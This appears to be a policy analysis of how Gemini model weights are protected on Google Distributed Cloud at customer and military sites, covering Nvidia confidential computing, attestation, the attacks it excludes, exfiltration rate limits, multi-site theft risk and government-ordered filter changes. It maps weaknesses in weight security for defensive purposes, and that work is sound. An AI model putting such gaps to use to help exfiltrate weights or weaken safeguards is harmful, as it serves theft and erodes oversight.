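To check an attestation report, a key server needs current information about what the approved hardware and software should look like and whether Nvidia has withdrawn its trust in a component. A connected server can look this up online. For air-gapped systems, Nvidia's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes a product called Trust Outpost, which stores the information locally. The key server can also be on site, as it is in Nvidia's general design, so the whole process can run without outside contact.

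The local copy is only as current as its last update. If Nvidia discovered a flaw in one version of its chip software and revoked that version on the first of the month, a site that receives updates on the last day of each month would keep accepting it for about four weeks.

Withdrawing a customer's permission to use the model is even harder. Google can't remotely take back a key that is already on site. It could issue keys that expire after, for example, 90 days, but then a base that missed a delivery could lose its model in the middle of an operation. Expiry might also have no effect on a model that is already running, unless Google's software checked the date and shut itself down.

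### What Gemini on GDC uses

Google and Nvidia have said since 2025 that Gemini on GDC uses confidential computing on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Google's announcement, reprinted in WWT's *Partner POV Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on premises*, mentions the feature and describes GDC as available in connected and air-gapped versions. Nvidia said that combining speed with confidential computing made it possible to offer Gemini on customers' premises.

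The companies are less clear about what the feature protects. A paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguishes confidentiality for the customer's data from confidentiality for the model. In *NVIDIA and Google Cloud Collaborate to Advance Agentic and Physical AI*, Buck promises confidentiality for customer data, writing that prompts and fine-tuning data stay encrypted and hidden even from the operators of the machines. Buck describes Gemini on GDC as a preview, which fits the connected version better than the air-gapped one.

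The second kind appears in The Paypers' news report on the 2025 announcement, *NVIDIA teams up with Google Cloud to bring AI reasoning to businesses*, which says model owners can protect their models against unauthorized access and tampering. Cirrascale makes a similar promise about its server.

Google therefore probably encrypts the weights on at least some customers' machines. The public documents don't show who holds the key to the weights at an air-gapped site, how often anyone updates the attestation data, or whether the Pentagon's classified systems use the same setup. GDC customers can manage the encryption keys for their own data, but those are separate from the key to the weights. A customer that also controlled that key might be able to get around the protection.

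### The limits of the hardware

According to Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model*, confidential computing is supposed to keep the weights from anyone with privileged access to the machines, storage or network. The document's exclusions include physical attacks, attacks that infer secrets from side effects such as timing, flaws in the model provider's software, and a compromised administrator of the key server. The operator can also switch the machine off at any time.

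The exclusion for physical attacks matters most here because the customer has the machine. Confidential computing protects best against an administrator working through software and least against someone who can open the case and has the skill and time to examine the hardware.

Nvidia has published little about how its GPU confidential computing works, which limits independent research. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) pieces together the design from scattered sources, because only one component was open source, and relies on informed speculation for parts the researchers couldn't test. They found security weaknesses and reported them to Nvidia. The presentation *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* calls the technology "a major step forward", but says that it doesn't always protect the information surrounding the encrypted data and that its proprietary parts still make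 analysis difficult.

RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported confidential computing as a next step, but RAND included it only from level 4 and set two strict conditions. The hardware must resist physical attacks, which AI chips did not do in 2024, and the encryption key must be created inside the protected area and never leave it. Nvidia's general design meets neither condition, because it doesn't cover physical attacks and stores the key on a separate server. The design could still be a strong addition at level 2+, where RAND doesn't call for confidential computing.

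A simpler safeguard would be to limit how much data can leave the machine. RAND gives an example of a server that can send out only 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, copying a one-terabyte model would take about 285 years. RAND advises assuming that a thief could need only a tenth of the data or less, but copying a tenth would still take more than 28 years. The limit needs no connection to Google and would still allow roughly 65,000 English words an hour, which might be enough for a small office. No public document shows whether GDC has such a limit.

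### Are classified sites safer?

In some ways a classified site may protect the weights better than Google does. It has guards, cleared staff and no connection to the internet. RAND's measures for level 5 include an isolated network and protection equivalent to what the government requires for Top Secret information kept in special compartments. A site that handles such information already has much of this, whereas Google's commercial data centers have to stay connected to serve the public.

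In 2024, RAND considered level 5 unachievable. But RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concluded that developers could use existing technology to build level 5 sites for running AI models, and recommended them for national security. These sites would use hardware that lets data flow in only one direction. Their fixed software and few connections would make it harder to patch a newly discovered jailbreak.

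A security clearance doesn't guarantee that the weights are safe. RAND notes that several US intelligence agencies have suffered severe breaches despite heavy spending on security. For level 3, it also recommends that the AI company or a high-end security firm guard the data center, rather than the building's owner. At a customer's site, the owner usually guards it. That is probably fine at a well-defended military base, but less so at a factory that disconnected its servers for safety. The government itself might also want the weights, and a foreign government could claim a legal right to them under its own law.

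GDC can also run close to military operations, where an enemy might capture the hardware. Keeping the weights only in volatile memory, as Cirrascale does, would help if someone cut the power in time and the enemy didn't also capture the encrypted copy and the key server.

### The risk of many copies

Each new site is another place where someone could steal the weights. The blogger elsiejang1 argues in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that a widely deployed model is only as secure as its least secure chip and data center. One theft is enough, because the thief can copy the weights.

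The numbers in this example are invented, and it assumes that a theft at one site doesn't make a theft at another more or less likely. If each of *n* sites has a yearly chance *p* of losing the weights, then:

chance of at least one theft in a year = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Sites | Yearly chance per site | At least one theft in a year | At least one theft in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 5% |
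| 20 | 1% | 18% | 63% |
| 20 | 0.2% | 4% | 18% |
| 20, one of them weak | 0.2% at 19 sites, 5% at the weak one | 9% | 36% |

Twenty fairly safe sites can together carry a substantial risk. Cutting the yearly risk at each site from 1% to 0.2% lowers the combined risk from 18% to 4%, but a single weak site more than doubles that 4%. Google would then gain more from fixing or closing the weak site than from improving all the others.

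Real sites aren't fully independent because they use similar hardware and software, so thefts would tend to happen together. If each site's chance of theft stayed at 1%, the chance of at least one theft would be below 18%. However, a flaw common to every site would probably raise each site's chance above 1%, because an attacker would have more to gain from finding it.

The example also leaves out the copies in Google's own data centers. If those were the easiest to steal, 20 well-guarded military sites would add little to the total risk of theft. The damage also depends on the model. A thief would gain almost nothing from an old Gemini that is no better than a model anyone can download, and Google accepts weaker security in such cases. Its newest model would be far more valuable to a thief.

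### Theft, misuse and changes that a government orders

Google defines security mitigations as measures to prevent "the unauthorized modification or exfiltration of model weights by unauthorized actors". Exfiltration means taking the weights out without permission. The table shows how this definition applies to five events at a customer's site.

| Event | Security breach? | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
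| A foreign spy copies the weights | Yes | Security mitigations |
| A cleared employee copies the weights to sell them | Yes | Measures against insiders |
| A cleared employee asks Gemini for help with a private attack | No | Refusals, and monitoring by the customer |
| The customer alters its copy without Google's agreement | Probably | Encryption and attestation |
| The government orders a change and Google makes it | No | The contract and Google's own review |

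Google must have meant "unauthorized actors" to include an employee who has permission to handle the weights and then steals them, because the "+" in level 2+ is partly about insiders. Read literally, the phrase might exclude that employee. The concern doesn't apply to an employee who only types prompts, because the weights stay where they are.

Google doesn't define who can authorize a change. The natural answer is Google, which owns the model, so a customer that secretly retrained its copy would be making an unauthorized modification. The answer is less clear if a government uses the law to force Google to cooperate, as the Pentagon threatened to do with Anthropic. Google might consider the resulting change authorized because its own staff made it, or unauthorized because the company never freely agreed.

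The April 2026 agreement reportedly requires Google to adjust filters at the Pentagon's request. Such a change would be authorized, and a filter that runs beside the model isn't part of the weights. The Pentagon's system could therefore meet every security recommendation in the Framework and still have far weaker safeguards than the public version. Only Google's review of deployment mitigations would cover the change.

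Confidential computing could at least keep Google informed about such changes, even if Google never saw any prompts. Google could include the filter in the software it signs and set the key server to withhold the key from any version without it. As long as the protection held and the customer couldn't change the key server's policy, the Pentagon would need Google to sign a new version before it could weaken the filter.
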